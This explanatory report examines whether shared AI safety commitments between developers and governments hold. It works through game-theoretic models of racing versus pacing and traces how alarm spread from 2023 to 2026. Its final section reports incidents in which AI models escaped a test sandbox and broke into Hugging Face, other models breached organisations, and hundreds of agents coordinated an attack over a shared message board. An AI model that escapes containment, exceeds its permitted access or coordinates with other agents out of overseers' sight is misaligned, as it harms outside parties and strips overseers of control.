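# When AI developers and governments reach shared safety commitments, and whether early agreements hold

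## What a shared safety commitment is, and what it means for one to hold

Since 2023, some governments and the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made promises about the safety of those systems. Some are policies that one company publishes for itself. Others are laws, understandings between heads of state, or pledges that many companies sign together. Most of the companies' promises are voluntary, and keeping one usually means spending time or computing power, or letting a competitor reach a market first. So a company deciding whether to make or keep such a promise has to guess what its rivals will do.

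In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, dropped its promise to pause development if it could not keep a model's risks low enough. Anthropic (2026) explained that its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had moved slowly, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly backed him within nine hours. Anthropic had weakened its commitment in February partly because it lacked such support from other companies.

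One explanation is that the promise came too early. Anthropic made it in 2023, when its rivals were not yet alarmed, but they were by the autumn of 2026. On this view, rivals agree once they are worried at the same time, and earlier promises have little substance or do not last. The view is common and plausible, but it is harder to test than it looks.

### The parties, and the forms a commitment takes

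A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) clearly qualify. Whether the leading Chinese companies do depends on how close to the highest level a company must be. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported in September that President Trump put the American lead over China at a year or more. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as closing the gap.

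The US government can join a commitment, broker one between companies, or make one compulsory by law, and its attitude has changed more than once. In February 2026 the White House science adviser recalled that Vice President Vance had tried a year earlier to shift discussion from safety to opportunity (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). By September the same administration was collecting signatures on a safety accord. The Chinese government deals with Washington directly. Other governments matter mainly by signing summit declarations and passing laws, and US states such as California also legislate.

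Outside evaluators promise little themselves, but they do much of the verification, which means checking that another party is doing what it promised. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he regards embedding them as the step that would make any promise to slow down checkable.

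A shared safety commitment is a promise about safety that two or more developers or states make to one another, or make in the same terms to a third party, so one company's own policy is not yet shared. Such a policy is usually a safety framework, in which a company publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one triggers. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, hoping that other companies would copy it and that governments would later write the idea into law. Both happened to a degree. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish something similar. Companies can also make joint pledges, like those they made to the White House in 2023, or sign voluntary accords that a government brokers, like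 the one six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. These commitments fall between a single company's policy and a law. A treaty, which binds states, would go furthest. The United States and China have no treaty on AI safety, only understandings between their leaders and an agreement to set up channels for talks.

The content of a promise matters as much as its form. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if its risks cannot be kept below a stated level. It may include an escape clause, which lets a party lower its safeguards under stated conditions, such as a rival not having equivalent ones. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. The rivals who backed Amodei in September were supporting pacing, not the pause commitment that Anthropic had dropped in February. In *We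 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called a general pause infeasible and undesirable. This difference resolves only part of the puzzle, because slowing down alone also hurts a company.

### Depth, urgency and what counts as early

The depth of a commitment is how far it requires parties to depart from what they would have done without it. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarised Amodei's list of possible agreements between governments. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves, would be the hardest of the three. The list runs roughly from shallow to deep, because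 a government that did not want AI-designed bioweapons gives up little by banning them but would have to give up something it wants to accept a speed limit.

A commitment's depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Anthropic credits its framework with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. That may be right, but a company worried about lawsuits or its reputation might have built many of the same filters without a framework, in which case the commitment was shallower than it looks.

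Shared urgency exists when each main party thinks severe harm is near enough to justify making sacrifices, and knows that the others think so too. A company whose leaders are privately frightened may still race if they believe that their competitors are not. Employees of several leading companies who signed a July 2026 petition for slower development similarly said that competitive pressure kept any laboratory from slowing alone. Public endorsements like those of 12 September help create this shared knowledge because everyone can see them. A warning shot, meaning an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger vivid to decision-makers, can have a similar effect if all the parties see it and interpret it the same way.

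The "main parties" to a limit among American companies are the companies themselves. For a limit that also covers China, they include the American and Chinese governments, and there the situation in September 2026 was quite different. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a comparable change of heart. Two weeks after the chief executives spoke, Trump told reporters, in remarks carried by CBS News, that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

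An early commitment is one made before the main parties share a sense of urgency, so two agreements signed in the same week can differ in whether they are early. The accord among American companies in late September 2026 arguably came after their leaders had reached shared urgency, while the understandings between Washington and Beijing from the same month look early.

### Three tests of holding

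A commitment holds if nobody weakens its text, its parties do what they promised, and they keep doing it when it puts them at a disadvantage. This report calls these the text test, the conduct test and the disadvantage test. People who say that an agreement "worked" often mean only one of these.

A vague promise passes the text test and the conduct test almost automatically. In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this meant no "major military operation" without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Unless someone defines "major" and "involved", both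 governments could keep the promise for decades without changing anything they do. The cost test would begin only if one military thought that waiting for a human made it too slow, and an outsider would then struggle to tell whether it had stopped waiting.

Anthropic's framework failed a different test. The company switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025, as it had said it would, so it passed the conduct test on that point. It failed the text test nine months later, when it rewrote the policy. By its own account the safeguards had come at a reasonable cost, and it made the change before its models reached the levels where the cost would have been severe, so the framework never really faced the cost test.

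A text can also lose force without anyone editing it. MeriTalk compared the declaration from the first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, with the one from New Delhi in February 2026. The Bletchley declaration, which had 28 signatories, focused heavily on safety, while the New Delhi declaration stresses voluntary measures led by industry. Whether this fails the text test is a judgement call, but if governments now work from the newer declaration, it seems more accurate to say that the Bletchley commitment has weakened than that it still holds.

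Some commitments cannot be put to any of the three tests because outsiders cannot read them. In early August 2026 the US government started a voluntary security review of advanced models before release, and NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) described its terms as unclear. On 9 September advocates were still asking the president to publish the framework behind the review, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether companies are following the framework closely or hardly at all.

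### The record from July 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Commitment | Parties | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Voluntary commitments to the White House | Seven US companies at first | Joint pledge |
| September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Company policy |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 signatories | Summit declaration |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | 16 companies at first | Joint pledge |
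| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear launch decisions | US and China | Leaders' understanding |
| July 2025 | Code of practice for general-purpose AI | EU and the companies that sign | Voluntary code under a law |
| September 2025 | SB 53 | California | Law |
| December 2025 | RAISE Act | New York | Law |
| February 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3, without the pause promise | Anthropic | Company policy |
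| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Governments at the India summit | Summit declaration |
| August 2026 | Security review before release | US government and developers | Voluntary programme |
| 12 September 2026 | Support for pacing | Heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI | Public statements |
| 26 September 2026 | AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | US and China | Agreement between governments |
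| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six US companies | Brokered voluntary accord |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military AI decisions | US and China | Leaders' understanding |

### Two claims that need separate evidence

The view that early agreements fail combines two claims. The timing claim is that rivals reach agreement when they share a sense of urgency. The weakness claim is that agreements they make before then are shallower than later ones, or break. Either could be true without the other. Companies might sign many pledges before anyone is alarmed, because signing looks good or helps them avoid a law, and then ignore them, which would count against the timing claim and for the weakness claim. Or they might sign almost nothing until they are frightened, while the few early agreements last.

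The weakness claim also risks being unfalsifiable. A promise that requires very little is hard to break, so anyone who counts both shallow commitments and broken ones as support will find support nearly everywhere. Strong evidence against the claim would be a deep early commitment that its parties kept even when doing so hurt their interests. The survival of a shallow early promise is little evidence either way.

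Evidence for the timing claim can be circular. Altman's 12 September post agreeing with Amodei was evidence of alarm, but it was also the agreement that the alarm is supposed to explain. Better evidence comes from before the agreement, or from actions that required a sacrifice. One example is Altman's statement, which Axios reported in July, that a security breach by OpenAI's own AI agents had forced the company to pause training.

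Even then, the companies may have acted for reasons other than alarm about AI. Berkowitz noted that the September endorsements came 51 days before the US midterm elections, as legislators were discovering that they could benefit politically from cracking down, and suggested that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid rules written by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, raised the possibility that the endorsements were a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies already in the lead. Fear of AI and fear of Congress rose in the same few weeks, so we can't tell from the September record alone how much each influenced the companies.

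There are also very few independent cases, because the same handful of companies and two governments account for most of the table's fifteen lines. Older promises have had longer to go wrong. A pledge from July 2023 has had more than three years, and the September 2026 accord about two months, so a simple count of broken promises would favour the later ones even if they were no more likely to hold. The US presidency also changed hands in January 2025. Companies that had made promises to one White House then faced another with different priorities, which would have strained those promises however much urgency anyone felt.

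Finally, parties that sign early may differ from those that sign late. If early signers care most about safety, they would have behaved well anyway, and early agreements will seem more effective than they are. But if they sign early because the promise requires no change from them, early agreements will seem less effective than a similar text signed by reluctant parties would have been. Signers do change from one agreement to another. Microsoft joined the 2023 White House pledge, but its chief executive attended the September 2026 meeting without signing the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

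Older treaties provide more cases, some with decades of evidence on whether they held. Amodei compared a speed limit on AI to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. But those treaties bound states, and missiles are much easier to count than improvements in an AI model, so patterns in the treaty record apply only partly to AI companies.

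## When it pays rivals to slow down together

Reporting on the July 2026 employee petition, Axios called the AI companies' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither defected than if both did. If AI companies are in this situation, a promise to slow down needs someone to punish cheats. But a company unwilling to slow down alone might still prefer to slow down if its rivals do, and then a promise could work with much less enforcement. Which situation the companies are in depends largely on how much they fear a catastrophe. A small game with invented numbers shows why.

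### A game between two companies

Two companies compete for a prize worth 100. Each chooses once whether to pace or to race, without seeing the other's choice. If they choose the same, they split the prize evenly. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both pace, 8% if one races and 10% if both race. L is the loss a company believes it would suffer in a catastrophe, in the same units as the prize. Its expected payoff is its share of the prize minus L times the chance of catastrophe.

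| This company | Its rival | Share of prize | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff if L = 300 | Payoff if L = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paces | Paces | 50 | 2% | 44 | 34 |
| Races | Paces | 80 | 8% | 56 | 16 |
| Paces | Races | 20 | 8% | −4 | −44 |
| Races | Races | 50 | 10% | 20 | −30 |

If the rival paces, the company gets 50 − 0.02L by pacing and 80 − 0.08L by racing. Racing brings in 30 more from the prize but adds six percentage points of risk, so pacing is better once 0.06L exceeds 30, or L exceeds 500. If the rival races, the company gets 20 − 0.08L by pacing and 50 − 0.10L by racing. Racing still brings in 30 more, but it raises the risk only from 8% to 10%, so pacing is better only once L exceeds 1,500.

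Below L = 500, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At L = 300, two companies that pace would get 44 each, but either could get 56 by racing while the other paces, so both race and get 20. Between 500 and 1,500, a company does better by pacing if its rival paces and by racing if its rival races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side needs only the assurance that the other will pace. At L = 800, a company that races while its rival paces gets 16 instead of 34. But if both are racing, neither gains by pacing alone, and each gets −30. Above 1,500, a company does better by pacing whatever its rival does.

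These thresholds are high. L = 500 is five times the whole prize, and a company that cared only about its profits could hardly lose that much. Its L would reach 500 only if the people running it also counted the harm to themselves and everyone else, or expected courts to make them pay for it. But alarm can also raise the companies' estimates of the risks. If new evidence convinced both companies that all three risks were twice as high, both thresholds would halve, and a company with L = 300 would be in an assurance game even if it thought a catastrophe would be no worse than before.

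In the prisoner's dilemma at L = 300, a company gains 12 by cheating on a rival that keeps its word, so a promise needs a penalty of more than 12 behind it. At L = 800 it needs no penalty, but each company has to believe the other will keep its word. So if companies sign while L is still around 300, either someone outside has to enforce the promise or it has to require so little that nobody gains by breaking it.

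### Alarm on one side only

If one company puts L at 800 and the other puts it at 300, both race. The less worried company races whatever its rival does. The worried company can work this out, and because it gets −44 by pacing against a racing rival and −30 by racing, it races too. The risk of catastrophe is 10%, the same as if neither company had been worried. One company's worry doesn't lower that risk unless it puts L above 1,500.

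Two worried companies can also fail to pace if neither knows the other is worried. Let q be the probability that a company with L = 800 assigns to its rival pacing. Pacing is worth 34q − 44(1 − q), and racing is worth 16q − 30(1 − q). Pacing is better only if 32q is at least 14, so the company needs to think there is at least a 44% chance that its rival will pace. Across the assurance range the required probability is 750/L − 0.5, which falls as a company becomes more worried, from 75% at L = 600 to 25% at L = 1,000. But if both companies are at 800 and each thinks the other is probably at 300, both race, so shared urgency has to include knowing that the others are alarmed too.

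Statements by chief executives are weaker evidence of an assurance game than they appear. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". Amodei said "I would prefer that", as Fudenberg and Koh report in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). A company at L = 300 could honestly say the same, because it prefers both pacing to both racing, but it would then cheat on the pause. The employees' point that nobody can slow down alone doesn't settle the matter either, since pacing alone is the worst outcome at both L = 300 and L = 800. A company turning down a chance to pull ahead of rivals it can see slowing down would be better evidence.

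### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

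A large µ means that skill decides the race and cutting safety gains little. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman looked for the equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its safety level alone. In one version of their model, none of the n teams knows any capability, even its own. If a team at safety level s cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. The cut also adds ε/n to its expected loss from disaster, because it would have won with probability 1/n anyway. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), and if µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

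They also solved versions in which each team knows its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. Putting µ = 2 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams never raises the risk, but adding teams usually does. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

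More surprisingly, it is always safest for teams to know no one's capability, not even their own, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. But if enmity and µ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own.

Two assumptions account for much of the pessimism in the model's results. First, a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a hated rival, whereas in the two-company game the loss from a disaster, L, can be many times the prize. Second, each team sets its safety level only once, so it can't respond to a rival's restraint by becoming more cautious.

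### When a catastrophe costs more than the prize

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes the cap on how bad a disaster can be. In its game, two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human thinking in almost every economically relevant area. If a state wins by racing, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. The harm from losing control is measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. By the paper's formulas, evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest both race if that harm is below about 1.6 and both pause if it is above about 8.9. In between, the outcome depends on trust. If the states are less sure that superintelligence is possible, these thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, so it may matter whether they sign an agreement before or after that uncertainty clears.

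Their model also covers a leader and a laggard. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. Once C passes about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because racing against a paused leader is its best chance of overtaking. So two states that agree exactly about the danger can still choose differently.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the idea that laggards take more risks. In each round of its game, a player chooses safe or unsafe development. Against a safe rival, the payoff is 2.4 for unsafe development and 1 for safe development, and against an unsafe rival, the payoffs are 2 and 0.6. Unsafe development also builds up a risk of losing everything at the end. Over a whole race, two players who are always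 safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Mutual safety is therefore better for both once the risk exceeds about 13%.

Each player in this experiment risks only its own winnings, so a careful player keeps them however reckless its rival is. Caution protects a player much less against a catastrophe that hits everyone, which suggests the experiment makes restraint look easier than it is. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put language models into the same kind of race and found that they followed more extreme policies than people, so companies simulated with language models are probably a poor guide to real ones.

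Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the research organisation RAND, reached a similar result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* for two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks. Each country is better off accelerating if the expected gain from getting there first exceeds the shared harm from taking risks to do so. Otherwise the countries are in a coordination game, where it is stable for both to hold back or for both to accelerate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also suggests that adding cumulative risks to a series of race games could create conditions for cooperation.

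In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's game, no country holds back alone, however afraid it is, because one accelerating country is enough to impose the full harm on both. If the same were true in the two-company game, a lone racer would bring the full 10% risk, so the lower threshold would fall from 500 to 375 and the upper one would disappear. The possibility that one racer could bring the full risk is the strongest part of the familiar argument that slowing down is pointless if somebody else will build the technology anyway, but it is a reason only against slowing down alone, and it makes a joint slowdown more attractive.

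### Arguments over whether it is a race

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the "if we don't build it, they will" argument. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that the assumptions behind the case for a US race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both are true, they argued, a race would raise the risk of a great-power war, of losing control of the AI and of damage to liberal democracy. They concluded that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game.

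In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) changed the payoffs one at a time. They began with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. They then cut the payoff when both race to 1, partly because a race gives safety researchers less time to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. This makes racing together worse for both sides, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

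Their other, more important change is to cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not let a country dominate its rivals, who could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres that run it. A country now gains as much when both hold back as when it races alone. But racing still never leaves it worse off than holding back, and leaves it better off if the rival races. Their case therefore also depends on cooperation bringing benefits of its own and on a country's restraint making its rival less likely to race. Both claims are plausible, but a game in which the players choose once and at the same time cannot represent the second.

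Doubts about the value of a lead have a large effect in the two-company game. If a lone racer got 65 instead of 80 and a lone pacer 35 instead of 20, the thresholds would fall to 250 and 750. The value of a lead may therefore matter as much as how frightened the companies are.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also denied, in July 2025, that a race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and developers were releasing many leading models for anyone to download. Their argument is more convincing about states than about companies. Abraham and colleagues noted the same year that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had pushed its AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race. But the worry that talk of a race could be self-fulfilling applies to companies too. An executive who calls AI development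 a race gives rivals a reason to think the company is less likely to pace, and if they put that chance below 44%, even a company at L = 800 gives up on pacing.

### What the two-company game leaves out

Companies make this choice repeatedly, which generally favours pacing. At L = 300, a company gains 12 by cheating once, but if its rival then races for good, it loses 24 in every later round. If there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another round with the same stakes, and catastrophe doesn't end the game, the threat of permanent racing is enough to keep both companies pacing. Abraham and colleagues modelled a version in which AGI could arrive in any round and end the game. They found that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and when cautious development brings good returns along the way. This is a problem for anyone relying on alarm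 to bring companies together, because fear is likely to be greatest when AGI looks close and few rounds remain in which to punish cheating.

Repetition doesn't help if the companies would rather race together than pace together. The two-company game rules this out by fixing the prize at 100, but faster development might make the prize bigger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let profits grow with capability. Two firms choose their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate g, expressed as a fraction of the maximum speed of development. The risk of disaster starts when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The "effective hazard" condenses the danger of an unrestrained race into a single rate, and three ranges follow:

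- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, because each earns more by racing forever.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that match its pace give up less growth.

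Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in this model. If a firm can see only the models its rival has released, the rival can race in private and build a lasting lead before anyone responds. In the middle range, where the danger alone is never great enough to deter racing, pacing lasts only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators to shorten the delay before rivals find out. Armstrong and colleagues had found that information raises the risk, but the teams in their model could use it only to judge how close the race was. Firms that can change speed can also use it to detect a rival's cheating.

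Even so, more transparency isn't always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh studied firms that can stop for good but fear their rival will never stop. Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also gives each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped. In their worked example, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, but the danger is so high that this can be enough for both to stop together. As detection gets faster, that equilibrium disappears, and only much faster detection makes it worthwhile for one firm to stop first.

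Adding more companies mostly favours racing. Suppose a company has four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of pacing. The chance that all four pace is 41%, below the 44% that a company at L = 800 needs against a single rival. If one racer is enough to remove the benefit of pacing, fairly high trust in each rival may not be enough to justify it.

A government that fined cheats more than 12 would turn the game at L = 300 into an assurance game, but one that wanted to beat another country could reward racing instead. Roussel and colleagues also point out that trying to win the next election can lead a ruling party away from its country's long-term interest.

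The omission that worries me-too optimists least may matter most: a company can believe that it is the safest builder.

Executives who agree with a rival's call for a slowdown may each still think the world would be safer if their own company stayed ahead. Suppose a company thinks the risk is 4% if it races alone and 12% if its rival does, instead of 8% either way. It then prefers to pace only if its rival paces and L is above 1,500. If its rival races, the company never prefers to pace, and the more it fears a catastrophe, the stronger its reason to race.

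If both companies think this way, both race at L = 800, even if each is certain that the other is just as alarmed. The closest case in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model is high enmity, where a team sees little difference between a rival's success and a disaster. Some people hold the same belief about rival countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Altman and Amodei have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. When companies or governments believe this, shared alarm about AI can make an agreement harder to reach, unless they also come to trust each other's safety work.

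## How alarm spread among AI developers between 2023 and 2026

In the two-company game, even a company at L = 800 needs some confidence that its rival will pace. Its leaders can gain that confidence only in stages. They have to see evidence that alarms them, the rival's leaders have to become alarmed too, and both have to say so where the other can hear. An executive who hides their alarm to avoid upsetting investors gives the rival no reason to pace.

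What company heads say also matters. If they all know that the others think AI could be disastrous one day, they have still learned little about whether a rival would delay a product this year.

Even then, alarm doesn't produce an agreement by itself. The political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how issues rise up a government's agenda, described three "streams" that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem that needs action. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, sometimes years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and the balance of power. Change becomes likely when all three meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. He was writing about governments, and his account is loose enough to fit most events in hindsight. It is useful here mainly because the streams repeatedly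 failed to meet. In 2023 the politics were fairly favourable but the danger seemed distant. By 2026 the danger seemed nearer but the politics were less favourable.

### The first wave, in 2023

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Elon Musk signed it. Six months later, the letter was being called "the great AI 'pause' that wasn't", according to Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* Research had continued, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reports, and developers went on to build much more powerful systems.

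A second letter, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* from May 2023, drew much more senior signatories from the companies, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its single sentence calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One stated aim was to create common knowledge, so that people who took the worst risks seriously would know how many others did too.

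When seven companies made their pledges to the White House in July 2023, the leaders of three major developers had already said publicly, in a statement that May, that AI might cause human extinction. But the statement gave no date for the danger and did not require signatories to give anything up, so a chief executive could sign it and still approve a larger training run.

Amodei signed the statement but opposed slowing down at the time. In September 2026, he wrote that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thought that studying them to learn about the dangers of later models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June 2026 essay, gives a similar reason why Anthropic did not seek binding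 rules in 2023 and 2024. The company thought that AI might eventually help people make biological weapons or escape human control, but nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, and a law written too early could easily have missed them. Anthropic supported transparency rules instead.

This account fits what Anthropic did at the time, though it is also convenient for someone whose company would have had to slow down. Anthropic's pause promise of September 2023 applied to future models, as one would expect from people who thought the danger was real but some way off. Many experts held the same view. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal for developers to pause together when tests revealed dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

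The 2023 pledges therefore came during a first, weaker peak of alarm. Concern was widespread and public, but few company leaders thought the harm was near enough to justify an immediate sacrifice. The pledges still count as early by the definition used here. If they later proved weak, the explanation would have to be that worry about a distant danger isn't enough to produce strong commitments, since the companies did see a danger.

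In Kingdon's terms, the politics of 2023 were about as favorable as they would be for some time. The White House was collecting pledges and Britain was preparing to host the first AI safety summit. The proposals were less developed. The March letter asked for a six-month pause without a ready way to check who had stopped, and *Coordinated Pausing* found only a handful of earlier papers on the dangerous-capability tests its scheme depended on.

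### Why test results did not create consensus

Anthropic had hoped that test results would spread alarm among AI companies. When a model crossed one of the thresholds in its framework, the company planned to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act as well.

By February 2026 Anthropic had concluded that this part of the plan had mostly failed, because its models were stuck in a "zone of ambiguity". For example, they passed most of the quick tests for biological risk, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing a quick test of biological knowledge is not strong evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large trial in a working laboratory to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

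An ambiguous test result is much more useful to the company that gets it than to anyone else. Anthropic could assume the worst and switch on its safeguards. A competitor would have had to pay for similar safeguards because of evidence that Anthropic found inconclusive and had gathered by testing its own product. Capabilities also tend to rise gradually, so no test forces everyone to decide on a particular day.

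By then, according to Anthropic, governments had also come to put competitiveness and growth first, and concern about safety was not growing automatically as models improved. That assessment was out of date by the end of the summer, at least among the companies.

### The incidents of 2026

On 7 April Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, including some that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. This evidence was easier to share than the biology results, because a program's maintainers can check a reported flaw themselves. Amodei wrote in his June essay that recent evidence, especially Mythos, had made AI's power and its risks "undeniable", and that Anthropic's peers were coming to accept positions it had held for years.

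On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic wanted the ability to pause but was not yet proposing that anyone slow down. In a June essay, Amodei proposed mandatory testing modelled on aircraft safety rules and cautioned against getting ahead of the dangers then emerging. He wrote in September that he had become convinced of the need to slow down "over the last few months", which puts his change of mind roughly in the summer.

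The event that did most to change minds was a break-in at Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data. In mid-July the company announced that it had detected an intrusion, and it suspected a major AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. SFist's *OpenAI Says Its Technology Acted on Its Own* (2026) reported that OpenAI had loosened the models' safeguards to test their hacking ability. The models escaped what was supposed to be an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for information that would help them complete the test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", Axios reported, and he told a podcast that companies might have to pace development so that society had time to prepare.

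How much this should have worried other companies depended on the cause. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that the models had shown more autonomy than any language model previously seen in a cyber operation. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to describing an AI as "going rogue", because people had chosen to relax the safeguards. If Cools is right and OpenAI was simply careless, a competitor could conclude that it only needed to be more careful than OpenAI.

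That conclusion became harder to defend as more came out. Down To Earth reported that Anthropic's Claude had breached three organisations during similar tests, and that Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. The blogger thezvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models for months with access to what amounted to a shared message board, and had noticed only after the original breach. Many people grew far more alarmed as they learned this, thezvi wrote. About 1,200 agents had communicated on a board, and 700 of them coordinated an attack. In September Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had been its own.

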